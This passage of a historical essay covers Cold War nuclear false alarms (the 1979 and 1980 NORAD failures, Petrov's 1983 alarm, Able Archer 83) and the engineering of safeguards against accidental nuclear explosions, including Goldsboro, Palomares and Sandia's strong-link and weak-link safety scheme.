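Caution also added risk because it took time. Kennedy took days to reconsider an air strike, as did Khrushchev to see that the missiles had to go. After Kennedy's speech, every extra day kept submarines, aircraft and missile crews close to one another and expecting war. If there was a 1% chance each day that some unit would start a nuclear exchange, the six days from the speech to the settlement would have carried a risk of about 6%, however well the leaders behaved. The delay was still the right choice, because an air strike on the first day would probably have been far worse. A faster link such as the hotline might have shortened the last part of the delay.

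Even if Kennedy's skill ended the crisis, the system deserves little credit for it, because nobody had planned for a president of such unusual judgement to be in office. Robert Kennedy later thought that if any of half a dozen advisers had been president, the world would very likely have gone to war. He was praising his brother, and the tapes show that on the first day he had himself talked about staging an incident as a pretext for invading. But several advisers did want to bomb the missile sites, and John Kennedy had only narrowly won the presidency.

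The readings conflict mainly over what to do next. Dobbs describes how officials who believed they had mastered crisis management tried to send similar "signals" to North Vietnam by gradually increasing the bombing. The North Vietnamese matched each escalation instead of backing down. At a meeting 25 years after the crisis, Sorensen drew a more modest lesson, stressing "the importance of avoiding any such crisis in the first place".

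## False alarms and the war scare of 1983

The false alarms of October 1962 came during a crisis, when everyone on duty half expected an attack. Three of the best-documented later ones came in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when most warning of an attack reached officers through computers. None led to a launch, but people who have studied them disagree about whether good procedures, sensible officers or luck prevented one.

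### From sensor to president

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars on the ground later track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls this double check a critical feature of the American system, because the same thing is unlikely to fool both kinds of sensor. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The moon would not have caused that false alarm on an infrared satellite, but the United States did not yet have any watching for missiles.

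In 1980 warning data went to four command posts. The most important was NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The others were Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and that centre's backup. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine missiles, sent data directly to all four. Other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. If anything looked suspicious, the four posts held a conference, which could escalate through three levels.

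| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, and 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None |

False reports are common because early-warning satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up many harmless sources of heat. Making them less sensitive would reduce false reports but increase the chance of missing a real missile.

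One of the four threat assessments followed a real launch. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands area in training, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, was on a conference call about the launch within a minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), a memo to his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Odom reports that the call ended after five minutes, when the missiles turned out to be heading for the Soviet peninsula of Kamchatka.

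### Two failures at NORAD

On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that officers caught the error because fairly calm relations with Moscow made some of them sceptical from the start, and because the radar sites reported seeing no attack. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

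NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual account, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the failure and could not. In a 1980 letter held by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. This is less reassuring than a tape mix-up, because nobody could be sure they had found the fault. NORAD did build a separate test site, so that engineers no longer had to run simulations on the working system.

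The failure of June 1980 is better understood. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

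NORAD had been constantly sending the other posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, when engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the false numbers came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

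The incident partly supports both theories of accidents. As Sagan would expect, a precaution caused the alarm, since the test message existed only to make communications more reliable. But another precaution exposed the error, because the posts could compare NORAD's message with data directly from the satellites and radars. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. NORAD had also been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, so it added a display that showed this.

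Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. They were more worried that stray data might confuse officers and keep them from recognising a real attack that followed. Sagan was less reassured, and pointed out that officers might have reacted differently if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. That was quite possible, since the launches from the Kurils came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, the sensors would have detected missiles while the chip was also producing false warnings on the displays.

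Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, wrote an account that is also less reassuring than the senators' report. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then rang again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

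The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, and a chip writing 2s could easily have produced the figure 2,200. However, Gates blames exercise tapes, which belong to the November alarm, so his story may combine the two events. He also heard it second-hand. If the story is roughly right, it shows a weakness in Defence Secretary Harold Brown's 1980 assurance to Carter that "human safeguards" would stop a false alarm from leading to anything irreversible. Officers at the command posts could compare several sources of data, but Brzezinski had only what he was told by telephone.

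The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

American war plans had recently made false alarms more dangerous. By 1979 they included an option to launch land-based missiles while an attack was still arriving. Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

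### What Petrov saw and did

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked reports from new Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the report as highly reliable and then counted five American missiles.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a likely cause of the false alarm in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on duty was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, which normally reduced the glare from the ground. But it was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun had lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and each reflection would have looked like a rocket engine.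 The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle, which fits this explanation, but nobody has confirmed that the clouds were there.

Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, adds that neither telescopes nor radar had confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was little reason for doubt at first. According to Forden and colleagues, radar gave the Soviet Union about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so even in a real attack radar would have detected nothing for about 15 minutes after the satellite alert. The small number of missiles was a better reason for doubt, though he could not be certain.

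Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The popular version appears in the title of i24NEWS's *The Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and prevented nuclear war* (2026). Hunt, in a review of David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, goes further and writes that Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", which could suggest he kept the alarm to himself. But Korducki, who draws on Hoffman's book, writes that he called his commanders and reported a false alarm.

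The last version is the most likely. Forden and colleagues thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered people calling him to ask for more information. His superiors therefore probably already knew about the alarm, and he gave them his judgement that it was false. He probably did not disobey anyone either, since his bunker's job was to check the satellites' warnings. It still took courage to overrule a computer system that its designers were very proud of. The military later investigated him, and he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for equipment that had gone into service too early.

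### Who stood above Petrov

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the article on the clouds, rejects the idea that Petrov saved the world. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki. Petrov was several levels down the chain of command and could neither order nor prevent a launch. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff, and then the political leadership. False alarms were fairly common, and each level had procedures for checking them.

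Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not practise launch on warning. If the leaders had believed the alarm, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have given the order itself only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

Other evidence conflicts with this. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) concludes that the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning, and Blair also thought that Soviet forces came to depend on it. But the report describes how a war in Europe would unfold, and it relies heavily on Warsaw Pact military writings. Plans for the middle of a war may not apply to a warning of five missiles in peacetime. Podvig's version is also consistent with Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s to let a few officers in a bunker launch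 a retaliatory strike if they lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. The Soviet Union would have had less need for this system if it expected to launch before the first explosion.

Even if Podvig is right, Petrov's decision may have prevented something dangerous. If he had confirmed the attack, the General Staff might have woken Yuri Andropov, the seriously ill Soviet leader, and given him a few minutes to decide whether to issue the preliminary command. American intelligence might then have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire. Nobody knows whether the officers above Petrov would have stopped the alarm first, or whether some of them had already dismissed it for their own reasons.

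A later false alarm did reach a Russian president. On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached them. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket's path soon showed it was no threat to Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

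The outcome fits Podvig's description of a system that prepares to retaliate and then waits. Relations were also much better than in 1983, and some commentators suspected Yeltsin of exaggerating the incident to distract attention from the war in Chechnya. But the case shows a limit to Petrov's reasoning, because a small number of missiles does not prove that an alarm is false. Military planners have long worried that a single missile could explode high above a country and blind its radars before the main attack.

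### The case that Able Archer frightened Moscow

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at a bad time, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to put new missiles in West Germany.

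The idea that the exercise nearly caused a war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its foreign posts an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and feared the exercise was cover for a nuclear first strike. He linked this to RYaN, an intelligence programme that looked for signs of a surprise attack.

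American intelligence also saw unusual Soviet activity. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises a secret report that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in 1990. The board's staff read American intelligence files, carried out more than 75 interviews, and found that the Soviet Union had flown over 36 intelligence missions against the exercise, well above the number for earlier exercises. Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They had also stopped all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

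The exercise had some new features that could have caused alarm. NATO had changed the format of its nuclear messages, and some American aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs that Soviet forces were raising their alert level but advised against raising the American one. The board called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he and his colleagues had acted on instinct, without guidance about Soviet fears. If the danger was real, the escape was lucky in Pelopidas's sense, since no procedure required Perroots to hold back.

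Perroots himself came to think the danger had been serious. When he retired in January 1989, he wrote that a Soviet air army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The State Department published his memo in 2021, in its official history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive, a private research group, then sued for the original, and in 2024 an appeals court let the CIA withhold it. In response, the State Department removed the published version and the rest of a 15-page appendix without telling the public.

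The Archive put the pages back online in November 2025. They include a reply to Perroots in which two senior CIA officials accepted that the Soviet air forces had been at an "abnormally high alert posture", and that another officer in Perroots's place might have recommended an American alert, which "could have serious escalatory consequences". The reply is good evidence of what the Soviet air forces did and how seriously some American officials took it, but it does not show why the Soviet commanders ordered the alert.

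### What the Warsaw Pact's files show

Miles used files from Moscow, Prague and East Berlin in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), and found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, intended mainly to test whether computers could help analyse intelligence. Officials did not agree on the list of 292 warning signs of an attack until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought the project a waste of time.

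The Soviet Union's allies also knew what the exercise was. An East German military report described the script in advance and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Czechoslovak report spent little more than a page on it. East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters who saw no preparations for war. A Soviet general said his side listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to fire.

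Miles finds no sign that the Politburo discussed the exercise. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov was too ill to attend meetings, and his security staff remembered no emergency visits to his bedside. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to Andropov, said the matter never reached the Politburo. No one has found Gordievsky's telegram. Miles thinks Gordievsky probably misread a routine report of rumours, because officers at KGB posts had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it.

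Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but he sees this as a normal response to large NATO exercises. He points out that the alert ended on 9 November, when the script turned to nuclear weapons and a real attack would have been easiest to hide. But this argument depends on exact dates, and the American board found that the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November.

Most of his documents also come from the Soviet Union's allies, who did not always know what Moscow was thinking, and the KGB's archives remain closed. Retired Soviet officials had reason to deny that they had panicked. A February 1984 article in Moscow's own military journal gives a different impression. It warned Soviet officers that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for a large attack, though the writer may simply have wanted them to be vigilant.

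Both sides cite General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. He told the National Security Archive (2018) that his unit and others went on "combat alert" during Able Archer. In an earlier interview, which Miles cites, he said commanders knew it was an exercise. Both statements could be true, since armed forces often take precautions against an attack they do not expect.

On this evidence, it seems likely that parts of the Soviet armed forces were nervous and took real precautions, while the political leaders did not expect an attack. It is harder to judge how much Perroots's restraint mattered. An American alert would probably have done little harm if Moscow was as calm as Miles believes, but it could have been very dangerous if Soviet commanders were already afraid.

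Miles's findings are also weak evidence of how the same leaders would have behaved in a worse situation. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, praises his research but asks how powerful a "match" Able Archer was, since Soviet officers had seen the exercise before. He suggests that Petrov's alarm may be a better test. Miles argues that the General Staff would have challenged Petrov's judgement if it had expected an attack, but that it accepted his judgement at once.

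### Dobbs's account and its reviewer

Michael Dobbs, whose work corrected several legends about the Cuban crisis, wrote about the events of 1983 in *The Six Minute War* (2026). According to the publisher's summary in the book's Fantastic Fiction entry, the Kremlin put its nuclear forces on high alert in response to a routine exercise. Sergei Akhromeev, then the deputy head of the General Staff, denied that there had been a general alert.

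The nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *Unfriendly Exchange*, admires Dobbs's book but notes that it gives little space to the sceptics. Lewis suspects there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. American officials dismissed Soviet complaints as propaganda and began to worry months later, as they pieced together the intelligence. A chronological account therefore makes the events look clearer than they did to anyone at the time. Lewis finds the mismatch worrying because in 1983 one side could have panicked without the other noticing, whereas in 1962 both leaders knew they were in danger.

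The belief that Moscow had been frightened had consequences whether or not it was true. A week after the exercise, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. Torigian thinks this belief helped persuade Reagan to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow.

### Records that could settle the dispute

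Several missing records could show which account is right.

| Missing record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Soviet General Staff orders for early November 1983 | Whether the alert was routine or a preparation for war |
| KGB telegrams of 8 and 9 November | Whether Gordievsky's warning existed and what it said |
| Notes of what aides told Andropov while he was ill | Whether he knew about the exercise |
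| American intercepts blacked out of the 1990 report | What Soviet units were telling each other |
| A British report on Soviet preparations for war, still largely secret when the 1990 report came out | What the British learned independently |
| Soviet logs and the inquiry into Petrov's alarm | How far the alarm went and who else rejected it |

The General Staff's orders would probably resolve the most uncertainty, because they should show why the alert was called and whether commanders were told to prepare their own attack. The American intercepts are the most likely to become public, though the events of 2025 show that even published documents can disappear. A genuine telegram would prove that the KGB was worried, but not that the Politburo was.

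### Whether false alarms have become rarer

Hart and Goldwater's figures are unusually detailed, and they show a worrying increase. There were 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 alone. That period is too short to establish a trend, and governments do not publish comparable figures today.

Serious responses to false alarms seem to have become rarer in the United States. The GAO, Congress's auditors, judged that the changes at NORAD should prevent errors like those of 1979 and 1980. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning systems had kept failing after 1980 but had caused no alerts. The best-known American false alarm since then was in Hawaii in January 2018, when a state emergency worker sent a missile warning to people's phones. Military commanders knew it was false, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction.

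Less is known about Russia. By 2000 its engineers had spent more than 15 years learning to filter out misleading reflections, according to Forden and colleagues, but secrecy would hide most failures since then. China is building its own early-warning network, and American defence officials believe it wants to be able to launch on warning. Its crews would have to learn which signals to distrust, partly from their own false alarms, as American and Soviet crews did.

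## Technical safeguards against accidental and unauthorised explosions

A nuclear weapon could explode without an order, in a crash or a fire or in the hands of a thief or a rogue officer, though none ever has. Governments could make such an explosion almost impossible by storing their weapons in pieces, but then they could not retaliate quickly. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because a weapon must always work when the proper authorities order its use, even after a surprise attack, and must never explode otherwise. Nuclear-armed states have balanced these demands differently, and have changed the balance over time (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

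### What a lock costs

Any safety device can break, and a broken one may turn the weapon into a dud. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that this risk led the US Army to resist an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons as complete systems.

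A safety switch usually makes a warhead only slightly less reliable. Suppose a warhead works 98% of the time, and engineers add a switch that sticks once in 500 uses. The warhead now works about 97.8% of the time, so an attack with 1,000 warheads would produce about two more duds. A country with thousands of warheads could easily tolerate that.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a crew from arming a weapon until someone sends them the code. It is a riskier safeguard because an attack that killed the people who hold the codes, or cut their communications, would make every locked weapon unusable. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because a submarine might have to retaliate after losing contact with Washington.

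In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American weapons in NATO countries. Many officers disliked them. Stevens (2001), an engineer who led much of Sandia's safety work, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that an air force officer was openly hostile to a Pentagon official over the locks. The military also refused to let Marv Gustavson, a weapons scientist who kept promoting the locks, join an official tour of NATO's nuclear sites.

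In a well-known 2004 account, Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros. He said that crews' checklists required them to make sure the dials showed only zeros, and that this lasted until 1977. The US Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

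No published document appears to settle whether the codes were all zeros. Blair had first-hand knowledge, and his account fits the command's emphasis on speed, but it rests largely on his memory. Even if he was right, no single officer could have launched a missile, because a launch required two officers in one control centre and normally two more in another. The codes were supposed to stop a group of officers who conspired to launch, so if they were all zeros, the United States lacked that protection in practice for more than a decade.

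### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

A government can also protect its ability to retaliate by letting more people order a strike. Eisenhower did this in the 1950s when he gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. An enemy then gains less by killing the president, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that delegating authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes the crisis less stable.

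The Soviet Perimeter system served the same purpose. It would let a few officers in a bunker retaliate if the leadership had gone silent. Sensors would detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and rockets would fly over the country and transmit the launch order by radio. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) notes that Soviet leaders never told the West about the system, so it could not deter anyone.

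Perimeter may still have made an inadvertent war less likely. A leader who trusts it has less reason to launch on warning, because he can wait to see whether the attack is real and retaliation will still follow if it is. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it on these grounds. The danger was that a few isolated officers might have to decide whether silence from Moscow meant that the government was dead or that the lines were down. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews with former officers, so it is hard to say how well it would have worked.

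### Sealed cores and the crash at Goldsboro

Accidents were less of a worry in the early years because American bombs travelled without their nuclear cores in place. A crew member inserted the core shortly before use. In the 1950s, several bombs fell from aircraft or were on board when aircraft crashed, and their conventional explosive went off, but without a core they could not cause a nuclear explosion.

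In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core inside the weapon, which made the weapon quicker to use and allowed it to fit on a missile. Only switches and other components then prevented an accidental explosion. Officials were confident in these components. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that an officer told Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accident "approaches zero". It also describes a more candid Sandia study of 1959, which called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the armed forces wanted weapons ready for use. Weaver cites another early estimate that, with weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off by accident was one in five each decade.

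On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The breakup pulled out one bomb's safety pins, as the crew would have done before an attack. The bomb's power came on, its timer ran and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground, it sent a firing signal. But a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe", and it kept the signal from reaching the detonators.

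NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from an American non-profit organisation, gives the popular version, in which every safety mechanism failed except one. The claim comes from Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, who wrote in a secret 1969 memo that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He added that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

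The official summary of the accident, which Stevens reproduces, is much less alarming. It states that one bomb landed with little damage, the other broke apart and neither exploded. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) quotes a speaker in an internal Sandia film who gives both interpretations. "Some people could say, hey, the bomb worked exactly like designed," the speaker says, while others could say that all but one switch had operated.

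The other mechanisms were supposed to respond when the bomb dropped, and it had dropped, so it is misleading to say that they failed. They could stop a bomb from exploding inside the aircraft or too close to it, but they offered almost no protection once it had fallen out. The cockpit switch was the only real safeguard against this kind of accident, which supports Jones's conclusion even though the count of failed mechanisms is wrong.

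That switch was not very reliable. The Sandia film mentions some 30 incidents in which such switches operated by mistake. In 1962, ground crews at an overseas base unloaded four bombs from an aircraft that had been on alert and found all four switches in the armed position. After seven months, a Sandia engineer traced the fault to a loose nut that had short-circuited a wire in the aircraft. Stevens notes that the Pentagon did not count this as an accident.

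Nobody has published the number of flights behind those 30 incidents, so the odds at Goldsboro are unknown. If the switch was wrongly armed on one flight in 1,000, a bomb that fell in the same way had about a 0.1% chance of exploding. That risk would have been small, but a thousand times the limit the Pentagon set in 1968 for accidents.

The second bomb was further from exploding. Its parachute did not open, and the impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. The bomb's high-voltage battery had never started. Engineers still disagree about whether its conventional explosive detonated. A 1987 Sandia review says it did, but *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), also from Sandia, says neither bomb's explosive detonated.

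Sandia's engineers had already foreseen at least part of the problem and designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better in such a crash. Kits for it were on their way to the air force when the aircraft crashed. Afterwards, the air force took bombs of this type out of service until it had installed the kits.

### Palomares, Thule and one-point safety

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling above Palomares in Spain. Seven of the eleven crew members died. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs, and the conventional explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The Americans removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. They found the last bomb in the sea in April.

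The 1968 bomber crash near Thule also spread plutonium. The explosive in all four bombs detonated on the sea ice and destroyed them. The clean-up took four months and removed about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow and water.

None of these explosions was nuclear, because the bombs were one-point safe. In these bombs, conventional explosive surrounds the core and has to go off evenly on all sides to start a full nuclear explosion. A crash or fire is likely to set off the explosive at a single point, which should blow the core apart instead. Wellerstein points out that not every American weapon of the period was one-point safe.

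Palomares and Thule are good evidence that the design worked, since six bombs passed an unplanned test. But six successes cannot show that the risk was tiny. Even a design that gave a nuclear explosion four times in ten would have about a 5% chance of passing six tests. Engineers' confidence rests on calculations and other tests, which have sometimes been wrong. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reports that better computer models had recently shown some earlier ones to be misleading, and that accidental nuclear explosions were a greater risk for some warheads than experts had believed.

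A crash can still scatter plutonium from a one-point-safe warhead. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely because it is far harder to set off. According to Drell and colleagues, detonating it takes an impact speed of at least 1,200 miles per hour, compared with 100 for conventional high explosive. However, the insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

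In 1983 the US Navy had to choose between a safer explosive and a conventional one for the warhead of its Trident II submarine missile. Using the safer explosive would have meant giving up about 10% of the missile's range, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or accepting slightly smaller explosions. The navy chose the conventional explosive, partly because submarines keep their missiles away from people. But the warheads sit around a rocket motor whose fuel can also detonate, so an accident while loading a missile might set off the motor and then the warheads. A safer fuel in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4%.

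### One in a billion and one in a million

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion.

| Situation | Highest permitted probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | One in a billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal conditions | One in a million per weapon, per accident |
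| The conventional explosive detonates at one point | One in a million |

The first two limits apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. For one-point safety, a nuclear explosion is one more powerful than four pounds of TNT.

Earlier requirements had set the limit at "one in a million" without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens explains that if it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100, which no politician could accept. A limit of one in a billion per weapon reduces the risk for the same stockpile to one in 100,000. Walske wrote that he did not expect the new limits to slow weapons development or make it more expensive.

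Sandia then set up a safety group, which found that nobody could tell whether existing weapons met the limits. In fires and crashes, their parts behaved in ways the designers had not expected. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers collected burned parts in a room to show visiting officials.

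This work led to a scheme called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that start the explosion. Switches called strong links control the openings in the barrier and let an arming signal through only if it has a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A strong link that receives a wrong signal locks in the safe position.

No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also contains a weak link, a part it needs to explode. The weak link fails at a lower temperature than the barrier and the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before its protection fails. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a sprinkler head, which has to melt long before the steel around it does.

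Engineers cannot directly test whether a weapon meets the limit of one in a million, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million realistic accident tests without a failure. Instead, they use two strong links and try to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 accidents, which would take about 3,000 tests. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million.

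The weakness of this method is that it assumes the links fail independently. If one accident in 1,000 defeats the first link, and the same fire or crushing force also defeats the second in a tenth of those accidents, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Such a shared failure is plausible, since the loose nut of 1962 armed four switches at once. Drell and colleagues conclude that it is "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon meets the limits. The limits are still useful as design targets, because engineers trying to meet them must look for a single cause that could defeat several protections.

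Real accidents are too rare to tell us much about how well the safeguards worked. According to Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Pentagon officially recognises 32 serious accidents, although the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds. If each of the 32 had carried a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding one in all 32 would have been about 72%. At 5% each, it would have been about 19%. Many of the weapons had no core installed, so the useful sample is even smaller.

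### The engineers' campaign

The 1968 standard did not make existing weapons safer. In 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He wanted to refit the older bombs with strong and weak links. Some Sandia managers objected that a refit would suggest their earlier work had been imperfect and would take money from new projects.

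Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, put their concerns in writing in November 1974. In his letter, Fowler urged the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon. Until then, he wrote, aircraft should carry them on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required. The government responded mainly by ordering more studies. The National Security Archive describes how senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred. Their reasoning was poor because the same record would have been quite likely even if the weapons had been thousands of times more dangerous than the standard allowed.

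On 18 September 1980 a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. Early the next morning the fuel exploded, killing one man and throwing the nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards into a ditch. The warhead did not explode or leak radioactive material. It had no strong or weak links, and it was closely related to a bomb that Sandia had listed in the 1970s as needing urgent attention.

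Four days before the explosion, an engine caught fire on a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota. A strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the nuclear weapons on board, which included short-range attack missiles. Engineers at Sandia had worried about the missiles' warheads since 1974, partly because a fire could break out when crews started their engines during an alert drill. That June, crews had started their engines in response to false warnings produced by a faulty chip at NORAD, so a precaution against a Soviet attack had also raised the risk of an accident.

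These missiles stayed on alert for another ten years. Stevens says a chance visit helped get them removed. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn came to Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported the dispute, and on 8 June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missiles off the alert bombers.

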